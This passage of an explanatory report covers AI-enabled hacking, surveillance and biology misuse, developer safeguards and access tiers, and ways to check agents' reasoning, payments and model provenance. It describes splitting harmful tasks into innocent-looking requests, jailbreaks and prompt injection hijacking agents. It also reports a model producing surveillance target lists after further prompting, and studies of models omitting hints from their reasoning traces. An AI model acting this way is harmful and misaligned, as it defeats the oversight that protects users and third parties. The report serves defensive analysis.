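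Hurried patches can do damage too. If each patch had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disrupting a vital system, a company installing 60 patches would have about a 6% chance of at least one disruption, and a company installing 1,200 would have about a 70% chance. These figures are only an illustration, since real updates bundle many fixes together and no company needs every fix. But testing still has to expand as more vulnerabilities are discovered.

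A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this risk. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault that grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence linking the outages to each other or to a cyberattack.

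Only the NSA outage was reported to be linked to flaws found by AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart properly after patching for the PHP flaws. The NSA referred to scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI wasn't the cause. The experts who told The Straits Times that rapid patching was probably a major factor may be right about the general strain, but the public evidence doesn't support that explanation for most of these outages.

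Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers overall. That could be true as defenders clear old flaws from widely used software, provided new code doesn't add flaws just as quickly. In the meantime, those who are slow to update their software suffer much of the harm from faster discovery of flaws.

### Surveillance as office work

Surveillance involves a lot of reading, translating and sorting, which agents can do from start to finish. Anthropic's September report describes a consultant for Mali's security authorities who used Claude to build a system for intercepting communications on all the country's mobile networks. A Chinese unit that monitored religious groups had once employed several teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produced thousands of investigations a month.

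The same skills help an aid organisation read messages in an unfamiliar language or a journalist search leaked files. In another case, a Chinese-linked operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach possible informants about Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated replies as they arrived, but it refused the operator's requests for help with covert interrogation. Elsewhere, it declined to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state "control".

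Uplift from AI is easier to infer here than in many of the break-ins, because the output is a report, a message or a piece of software, and one person can now produce what used to take a team. It is still unclear how often officials acted on the material.

### Why laboratory work is different

Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could help develop weapons. The company doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Research on how a virus causes severe disease can help people develop a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous, and a scientist may not know what a sponsor plans to do with the results. The Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive.

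Claude mostly helped with planning studies, analysing data and writing. In one case, it drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a dangerous influenza virus, but safeguards on the stronger models restricted the researcher to weaker ones. Anthropic judged the uplift in that case limited and mainly clerical.

The evidence from cyber operations doesn't apply to laboratory work. An agent can attack a computer directly through software. It can write code, run it, read the error and try again within seconds, at almost no cost. In a laboratory, someone has to obtain materials, handle them correctly and keep equipment working. An experiment may take weeks, and a failed one may not reveal whether the plan, the sample or the person's technique was at fault.

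The time agents save depends on how much of the job they can do. If they do 85% of the work in a break-in, ten times as fast as people would, the whole job takes about 24% of the original time (15 + 8.5). If planning and writing make up 20% of a laboratory project and AI speeds them up by the same factor, the project still takes 82% of the original time (80 + 2). The 20% figure is invented, and the calculation covers only speed. Good advice could also help someone avoid a failed experiment or choose a better one, which might matter more than the hours saved.

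The laboratory work involved in biology is a reason to measure its risk separately, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Anthropic says it could rule out that its 2025 models would meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research, but can no longer do so for its current models. A direct test would ask people with similar training to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure, give a random half of them an AI system, and compare how many succeed with and without it.

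## Deciding who may use dangerous capabilities

A developer that can't rule out its model helping someone build a weapon can still limit who gets that help. It can train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers with separate software, look for signs of misuse across an account's activity, check customers' identities, and withhold its strongest models from the general public.

### Refusals and classifiers

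Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them, so the same refusals apply to everyone who uses that version. A misuse classifier is a smaller, separate model that flags requests or answers on restricted subjects, whereas a prompt injection filter looks for commands from third parties in the material an agent reads. A developer can retrain a misuse classifier, or switch it off for one customer, without changing the main model.

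OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that help separate the effect of outer screening from the effect of training a model to refuse. OpenAI tested how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of the requests, and with 2.0% under the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, which removes the outer screening. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0%.

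Trained refusals stopped nearly all requests this blunt without help from the screening. One test prompt, for example, openly asked for a complete program to bypass a Mac's password protection. Someone who intends harm would probably word the request less openly.

### Harmful work in ordinary pieces

A well-trained model should refuse to break into a web shop and copy the customers' card details. But an attacker could instead ask for a list of the shop's public pages, then the version of its login software, then a script that checks for a known flaw, and finally help with a slow database export. The shop's own technician might ask for any of these in a normal week. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 split its work into requests like these.

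An agent's task is also harder to judge because the harm often depends on facts that the request leaves out, such as who owns the server. A task can change after the model has accepted it. An agent that is testing a backup may find a file of passwords, and what it does next matters more than the original request.

AgentHarm, released in 2024, was an early benchmark of how agents respond to harmful tasks. It gave them simulated tools and openly malicious, multi-step tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment. It scored whether an agent refused and, if not, how much of the task it completed. Leading models of the time complied with many requests even without a jailbreak. A simple jailbreak made them comply more often, and they could still do the work competently. Because the tasks were openly malicious, the results are weak evidence of how agents respond when someone splits a harmful task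 into innocent-looking pieces.

Newer results are patchy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its Mythos 5.1 model refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as three other recent Claude models. The stronger model was therefore no worse at refusing, but the comparison doesn't show how many malicious requests it accepted. By contrast, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. A good model wouldn't refuse every dual-use task, but if a model never refuses, the user alone decides how its capabilities are used.

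### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about 1% of the alarms would be correct, so an investigator would read, on average, about a hundred innocent requests for every malicious one.

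Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 was deliberately launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because even one successful weapon maker could cause a catastrophe. The block was fairly mild, since a less capable model, Opus 5, answered the questions that the classifier flagged. That is tolerable for someone asking about a blood test, but not for a professional biologist who needs the stronger model.

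In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. If the false-alarm rate in the example above fell by as much, from 1% to 0.15%, still only about 6% of alarms would be correct. Anthropic later reported that its cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per Claude Code session. But part of that drop came from a looser rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, though not write exploits for them, so fewer interventions don't necessarily mean the classifier is more accurate.

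Several alarms from the same account are much stronger evidence of malice than a single alarm. In the example, a malicious request is 99 times as likely to set off an alarm as an innocent one. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker who sends only malicious requests. The odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm on its first request raises them to 99 to 9,999, or about a 1% chance. An alarm on the second request makes them nearly even, and a third raises them to about 97 to 1.

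One person's requests tend to resemble each other, so a virology teacher who sets off one false alarm will probably set off more, and her third adds little evidence of misuse. Busy accounts also collect false alarms by chance. With a 1% false-alarm rate, about 8% of honest accounts that send 100 requests would have three or more alarms, but fewer than one in 100,000 would have eight or more. An investigator therefore has to compare the number of alarms with the amount of traffic and look at what the flagged requests have in common. Four mildly suspicious steps are stronger evidence of misuse if they all concern the same web shop and the user doesn't work there.

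This kind of detection requires a company to keep records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring of its Mythos models, with exceptions for some customers. Attackers can respond by spreading their work over many accounts, as the Bangladeshi fake-news operator did with 29. Requiring a different passport for each account makes this much harder.

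### Access schemes in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now relax some safeguards for people and organisations they have vetted. Anthropic, for example, makes Fable 5.1 generally available but restricts access to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers of access for security work, and OpenAI has two, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes specialised models with two tiers, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers OpenAI's general models.

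| Scheme | Who can apply | What it allows | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Photo ID or business verification, description of the work; secure logins for organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Evidence of a testing record, background checks, controlled devices |
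| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Detailed review with the US government, stricter device security |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models | Identity or organisation checks, intended use; a hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, fewer refusals on the newest general ones | Organisation review; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
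| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university labs | Biology models for internal research | Verification, research plans; further review for the stronger tier |
| OpenAI biology access | Organisations | General models for biology research | A purpose that fits the institution's mission, controls on insiders |

Anthropic also developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The programme opens the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models to more biology work. Anthropic's cyber programme prohibits some conduct in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

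The newest models have the strictest approval requirements. Blue approval reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval. The biology schemes rely heavily on institutions, perhaps because an employer, unlike an AI company, can check what happens in its laboratory.

These checks establish who an applicant is and whether their job explains the request, but they can't show what the person will do after approval. OpenAI tells applicants that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

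### Defenders who don't qualify

Independent researchers, however skilled, can apply for only the lowest cyber tier at either company. Anthropic's Defense Access lets them confirm and assess flaws, but exploit development is in a tier for organisations. This restriction is awkward because testers often need a working exploit too. A small testing firm can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services, and can provide a recent report or client reference.

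Location and waiting times also affect access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Mythos 5.1 was at first open only to some American organisations. Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is slowing its reviews. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind the decision.

A developer can offer some of a model's benefits without giving people direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer a model themselves. The company's Claude Security product instead uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. For the owner of a small web shop, this is probably more useful than access to the model. It is less helpful to a researcher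 whose question the product wasn't built to answer.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader objection that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Both companies also sell security products, so some applicants may be their competitors. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Governments also influence who gets access. US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 earlier in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations only after the government approved. Somebody has to make these decisions if access is restricted, but the companies could publish how many applicants they reject and let an outside body hear appeals.

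### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

Anyone who steals an approved user's login also gets that user's approved access. Criminals already look for such credentials. Anthropic's September report, for example, describes the theft of an AI company's access keys.

Both companies have therefore tightened their login rules. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to register a physical security key, which holds a credential that nobody can copy to another device. Account recovery after losing the keys involves a 48-hour wait, which gives the real owner time to notice an impostor. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that individuals must pass a government ID check. On December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived API keys, which are passwords for programs, in its Defense tier. OpenAI also requires its biology customers to report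 suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Identity checks can also go wrong. OpenAI had to remove access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to reapply.

A hardware key doesn't stop prompt injection or a dishonest employee who has a genuine key. If prompt injection hijacked an approved tester's agent, that agent would refuse fewer requests than an ordinary customer's. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive production systems, and to have software review risky actions before the agent takes them.

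### What a six-month delay can buy

Access rules don't bind people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer can train the model to refuse, but users can retrain it to comply, and the developer has no accounts to monitor or close.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, still judged one of them, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These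 findings are compatible, because a few months can make a large difference when models improve this quickly.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open-weight models makes the dispute over restricting Anthropic's strongest models pointless. That goes too far, because defenders can do a lot with a six-month head start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 organisations received access to Mythos Preview in early April and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Anthropic then offered access to about 150 more.

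Finding a flaw early helps only if someone fixes it in time. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws as soon as a new model is ready, and each week they repair 5% of those that remain. About 2,100 are still open after seven months (30 weeks), compared with about 4,200 after four months (17 weeks). Attackers could therefore have twice as many flaws to exploit if the delay matches the lowest estimate rather than the highest. Slow approval also leaves more flaws open, because a defender who waits two months for access has two months less to make repairs. This is a good reason to vet defenders quickly and in large numbers.

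The delay also doesn't stop attackers from learning from the repairs. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet shipped them to users. This didn't require the best model, so keeping a stronger one restricted wouldn't have helped, but shipping the fixes sooner would have.

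A delay also doesn't protect equipment that nobody updates, or stop a government that has a strong model of its own. After the six months, anyone can download a model with roughly the capability that the developers had restricted, and nobody can recall it. A developer can restrict each new model in turn, but each restriction helps only until downloadable models catch up. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, could shorten the delay further. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, so identity checks and account monitoring may help preserve the delay as well as catch criminals.

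Epoch AI's figure covers only cybersecurity. In biology, nobody can make people immune to a virus as quickly as a developer can patch software. Six months would help there only if governments and laboratories used the time to prepare, for example by improving disease surveillance or starting work on vaccines.

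## Checking an agent's reasoning and actions

Vetting a customer doesn't show what the customer's agent will do in a particular run. People who want to check each run often ask for "verifiable reasoning", but that phrase can cover three separate claims. Suppose the email assistant pays an invoice. The first claim is that its written reasoning shows what actually led it to pay. The second is that the payment meets a stated requirement, such as the owner's spending limit. The third is that the advertised model produced the payment request from the text it received. Each claim needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does little to support the others.

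### Whether the written reasoning shows the real cause

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A trace is faithful if it shows what drove the decision. An unfaithful trace can still read well. For example, an assistant might write that it compared an invoice with past orders when the word "urgent" in an email drove its decision.

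*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the usual test of faithfulness. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

In the best-known result, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail isn't a sign that a trace is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out what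 looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 and picked an intermediate value of 0.8 to produce that answer.

At such disclosure rates, an investigator learns little from finding no mention of an influence in a trace. Suppose the investigator initially puts the chance that a suspicious email swayed the assistant at 10%, then finds no mention of the email in the trace. If the model discloses such influences 25% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%, compared with about 1% if it discloses them 90% of the time.

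Later tests found higher disclosure rates, but also showed how much the rates depend on the method. Young gave 498 questions and six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

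The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the judge. For the professor hint, Young's main judge, a language model, counted 53.9% of the influenced traces as faithful. A second method, which accepted any trace containing phrases such as "the professor said", counted 97.3%. A model that mentions the professor but claims to have reached the same answer independently can pass the second test and fail the first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Hint tests are therefore better for comparing models under the same conditions than for measuring a single true rate of honesty.

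People who see only a model's final answer miss even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. The reverse happened in only 0.5%.

### Hints that a model has to work out

A model can easily use the hints in these tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. If it has to do a long calculation, it may need to write it down, which would leave evidence for a monitor. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this idea on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. The harder hints encoded that answer, for example as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with 0 standing for option A, 1 for B and so on. With X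 = 23 and D = 3, the remainder is 2, which stands for option C.

All 11 models followed the simple hint more often than chance, often without mentioning it. GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer with no hint. With the harder hints, this difference fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most of the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the harder hints fairly often, but it nearly always showed its working.

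This is encouraging for anyone monitoring an agent during a complicated attack, but less so for a simple one, such as paying the wrong account, which takes no arithmetic. Models also differ in how much they can do without writing out the steps. Writing them out raised Opus 4.8's accuracy on multiplying long numbers by at most 12 points, so it could already do most of that work silently. The models often showed their working even when they didn't need to, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that this habit might disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in recent models.

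### Changing a step in the reasoning

A researcher can also change a step in the agent's reasoning. If the step contributes to the answer, the answer should change in a predictable way.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models puzzles in which one invented name leads to another through two to six steps. In one test, they replaced a name in the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. In another, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with its activity from a run where the step had a different result. The answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases.

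They conclude that editing the text overstates faithfulness, because a model may reread the altered text and follow it even if it had reached its original answer some other way. Part of the gap may come from the method, though. When they changed the internal activity for the underlying fact in the question, the answer changed in only 83% of cases, so the internal test could hardly have matched the 88.2%. The weaker Qwen3-1.7B is a clearer cause for concern, because its score on the internal test fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which tests the effect of inserting wrong steps, also finds that task difficulty affects how much the trace matters.

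All these tests are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answered "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked the reverse.

The business owner's technician could run the same kind of experiment on a suspicious payment by rerunning the task many times with a dummy payment tool, with and without the email. If the assistant pays in 90 of 100 runs with the email and 10 of 100 without it, the email had a large effect, whatever the trace contains.

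A reasoning trace can be perfectly faithful even when the decision it records is wrong. For example, a hijacked assistant might truthfully write that it is paying a new account because an email told it to. This could help a monitor stop the payment, but only if the monitor reads the trace before the money is sent.

### Whether the result meets a requirement

Another approach checks only the agent's result, not how the agent reached it. For code, the simplest check is a test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected answer. A test covers only those inputs, and the test itself can be wrong, as one was in Vaid's experiments.

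A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Someone writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, a person or an AI system writes a proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks that every step follows. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because the proof assistant rejects invalid steps no matter how persuasive the explanation around them is.

Suppose an agent writes a program that should never send more than $5,000 a week. The program keeps a running total of what it has sent, but it subtracts credit notes, which are refunds that suppliers promise. After sending $4,900 and receiving a $1,000 credit note, it has a total of $3,900 and may send another $1,000, which brings the money sent to $5,900. Ordinary tests could easily miss this case. An attempt to prove that the money sent never exceeds $5,000 would fail and expose the mistake. But if the statement being proved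 also subtracts credit notes, the proof succeeds even though the program can still send more than $5,000.

People therefore have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the proof describes the program that actually runs. Professional teams face the same problem. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that proves which model wrote a reply. Its developers used Lean to prove the protocol's security, but they don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

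### A payment and the owner's signed permission

A payment has the simpler requirement of staying within what the owner authorised. CaMeL and similar designs enforce such rules in the software around the agent. A digitally signed permission also lets an outside party, such as a shop or bank, check that a payment follows these rules.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works this way, in two stages described in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). The user first signs an Intent Mandate, which records the instruction. When the agent finds something that fits, the user signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase, or the agent creates one itself if the purchase meets the user's conditions exactly. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) gives the example of up to three units of an item, at $100 each, from a named seller, before a set date. OpenAI and Stripe also have a protocol for agents'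 purchases, and Visa has one that lets shops authenticate an agent.

Suppose the owner's bank accepts a similar permission for invoices, and the assistant has already paid $3,000 this week. The bank's software would check two proposed payments against the permission as follows.

| Check | What the owner signed | Routine invoice | Invoice with a new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Owner's signature, this assistant's key, expires Sunday | Valid | Valid |
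| Payee | Account numbers on the saved list | On the list | Not on the list |
| Amount | $2,000 per payment, $5,000 per week | $1,240, weekly total $4,240 | $900, weekly total $3,900 |
| Purpose | An unpaid invoice that matches an order | Matches | Matches |
| Result | | Pay | Ask the owner |

The purpose of a payment is the hardest condition to check, because software can only compare records, such as an invoice number with an order number. A permission to buy "office supplies" would be hard to enforce at a shop that also sells gift cards.

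The verifier also has to confirm that the permission belongs to this payment and names the requesting agent's key. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that the approved order and the payment carry the same digital fingerprint, so a change to the order breaks the match. Checking the signature isn't enough, because a thief could present a validly signed permission twice or in a different transaction. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses these two weaknesses.

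Simultaneous payments can also get past a spending limit. If two copies of the assistant each propose a $1,240 payment at once, the check may compare each with the same weekly total of $3,000 and approve both, even though together they would raise the total to $5,480. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money against the limits before the agent receives a single-use credential.

Much of this work is still at the design stage. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a system that would also enforce signed permissions and keep a tamper-evident record, but its evaluation is so far only planned. *Beyond the Mandate* assumes in its analysis that the screen where the user approves a purchase displays it accurately and doesn't depend on a language model. If the assistant wrote the description on that screen, an attacker could change what the user thinks the signature covers.

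Comparing a payment with the owner's instructions, even correctly, cannot reveal that those instructions rested on a false belief. Suppose the assistant reads a fake notice online and reports that the packaging supplier has changed banks. The owner believes it, adds the new account to the saved list and signs a permission. The payee, amount, purpose and signature all pass, and the money goes to the attacker. The record shows that the owner approved the payment, which might make the money harder to recover. Calling the supplier on a number the owner already had would expose the fraud.

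### Whether the named model really ran

A company that uses a model over the internet sees only the text that comes back. The provider might use a cheaper model without saying so, or an attacker might alter the reply in transit. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that the quality of a reply does not reliably show which model wrote it.

A provider can use a cryptographic proof of computation to show which model produced a reply. It first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights (the numbers that define the model). With each reply, it supplies a proof that the model with those weights produced this output from this input. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

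Checking a model's work can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and reports the result as C. Repeating the calculation by the standard method takes about a billion multiplications. The customer can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the provider couldn't predict r. Full proof systems use similar but more elaborate random checks and tie them to the published commitment.

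Producing the proof is expensive. The table compares FlashProve with Sable, a system that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active at a time | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text in the tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing needed, compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
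| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check that proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| What a proof covers | By default, only the next token | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost ratios aren't directly comparable, because the two teams measured against different ways of running a model. Still, progress has been quick. zkLLM, a 2024 system, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is tolerable for a single contract, but an agent that makes 100 such requests in a morning would run up $6.40 in proofs.

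Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary models varies with the hardware. Solberg found that the whole-number version of one model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proof won't apply to the model they are using.

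*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by leaving the served model unchanged and checking that random parts of its calculation are correct to within a permitted rounding error. If a share σ of the work is bad, *k* random checks find at least one bad part with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. At σ = 0.5, twenty checks would miss the problem about once in a million times. But the default settings tolerate any bad share below 0.5, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be acceptable for catching a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but it doesn't protect an account number, which a single altered digit makes wrong. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would require about 6.6 times as many checks for the same chance of detection.

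*TOPLOC* uses a fingerprint that needs fewer resources, storing 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision. Song points out that the checker needs the weights and the full input, which customers of a closed model don't have.

### Chips that certify their software

Attested hardware provides a different kind of evidence with much less overhead. When a protected chip starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that record with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If the fingerprint also covers the model's weights, a match is evidence of which model ran.

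Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing reduced the throughput of Nvidia's B200 chips by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard set-ups. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4–8% on the older H100. They also ran models with up to 70 billion parameters on protected general-purpose processors. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that replies took about 21–30% longer. Because these results vary so much, a buyer needs figures for the intended model and workload.

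The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the model provider. Song lists the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to physical eavesdropping as possible weak points. A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on any of these, but at current prices most customers would probably choose to trust the chip maker.

Neither method protects the owner from a hijacked agent. If a stranger persuades the assistant by email to request a payment, the proof would still be valid, because the advertised model did run and did produce that request from an input that included the email. Song explicitly says the system does not guarantee that what outside tools return is true.

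For an ordinary invoice, checking the signed permission takes almost no computation and stops a payment to an unlisted account, whichever model the agent is running. A proof of computation is more useful when it is unclear which model is running, for example when an outside evaluator has tested one model and needs to confirm that the company serves the same one to its customers.

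## Making agents identifiable and their activity visible

Signed permissions and proofs of computation help people who already know which agent they are dealing with. But a website owner often can't tell whether a visitor is an agent, and the residents in the warehouse dispute don't know that 20 of the accounts in their forum are run by software.

People need different information about an agent depending on their role. The business owner needs to know what the assistant did overnight. A supplier needs to know whether a visitor to its website is an agent, and whom that agent represents, before accepting a large order. An investigator tracing a misdirected payment needs a record that nobody has altered. The public can't inspect these records, but it can ask how developers test their agents and how the agents fail.

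The best overview is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a survey of what developers disclose about their agents. It covers 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public material and correspondence with developers, but didn't test the agents. Only four developers sent substantive corrections. So if the Index doesn't list a safeguard for an agent, the researchers found nothing published about it, but the agent may still have it. Some of the products have probably changed since the end of 2025.

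### Signed identifiers

A program that visits a website normally sends a User-Agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program, which anyone can copy. The developers of seven of the 30 agents published stable strings and the internet addresses the agents use, so a website can check that the two match. Six agents sent strings like those of the Chrome browser from home or local addresses, which made them look like ordinary people.

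A digital signature is harder to fake. The software around the agent uses a private key to sign the main parts of each request, such as the page address and the time. The website then checks the signature using the matching public key, which the agent's operator has published. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that signed its requests.

The signature identifies OpenAI's service, not the customer. The website needs separate evidence that the agent acts for the business owner, such as the signed permission that a bank could check before a payment. A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is doing what the owner wants, because a hijacked agent signs its requests too.

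Signing helps honest agents earn trust but doesn't expose dishonest ones, because an attacker can leave the signature out or remove it from an intercepted request. The website then receives an unsigned request, which could come from a person, an honest agent without a key or a criminal's program. The site might let all of these visitors read its pages but require a login to place orders.

A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can pose as the agent until the operator withdraws the key. Short-lived keys limit the damage. Websites also have to reject copies of earlier signed requests.

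Some honest developers avoid identifying their agents because websites that recognise agents can also block them. According to Staufer and colleagues, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that its assistants fetch pages for a user just as a human assistant would. The comparison is fair for reading a page, but a human assistant who places an order usually names the company they are ordering for. Developers will probably adopt signing more widely if websites reward it, for example by letting signed agents skip CAPTCHAs.

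### Activity logs

A useful log records the time of each action, the user's instruction, what the agent had read, the tool call, the permission that allowed it and the result. The surrounding software should write the log rather than the model, since a hijacked model could leave out evidence of what it did.

To make tampering visible, the software can add a fingerprint to each entry that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

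fₙ = H(entryₙ, fₙ₋₁)

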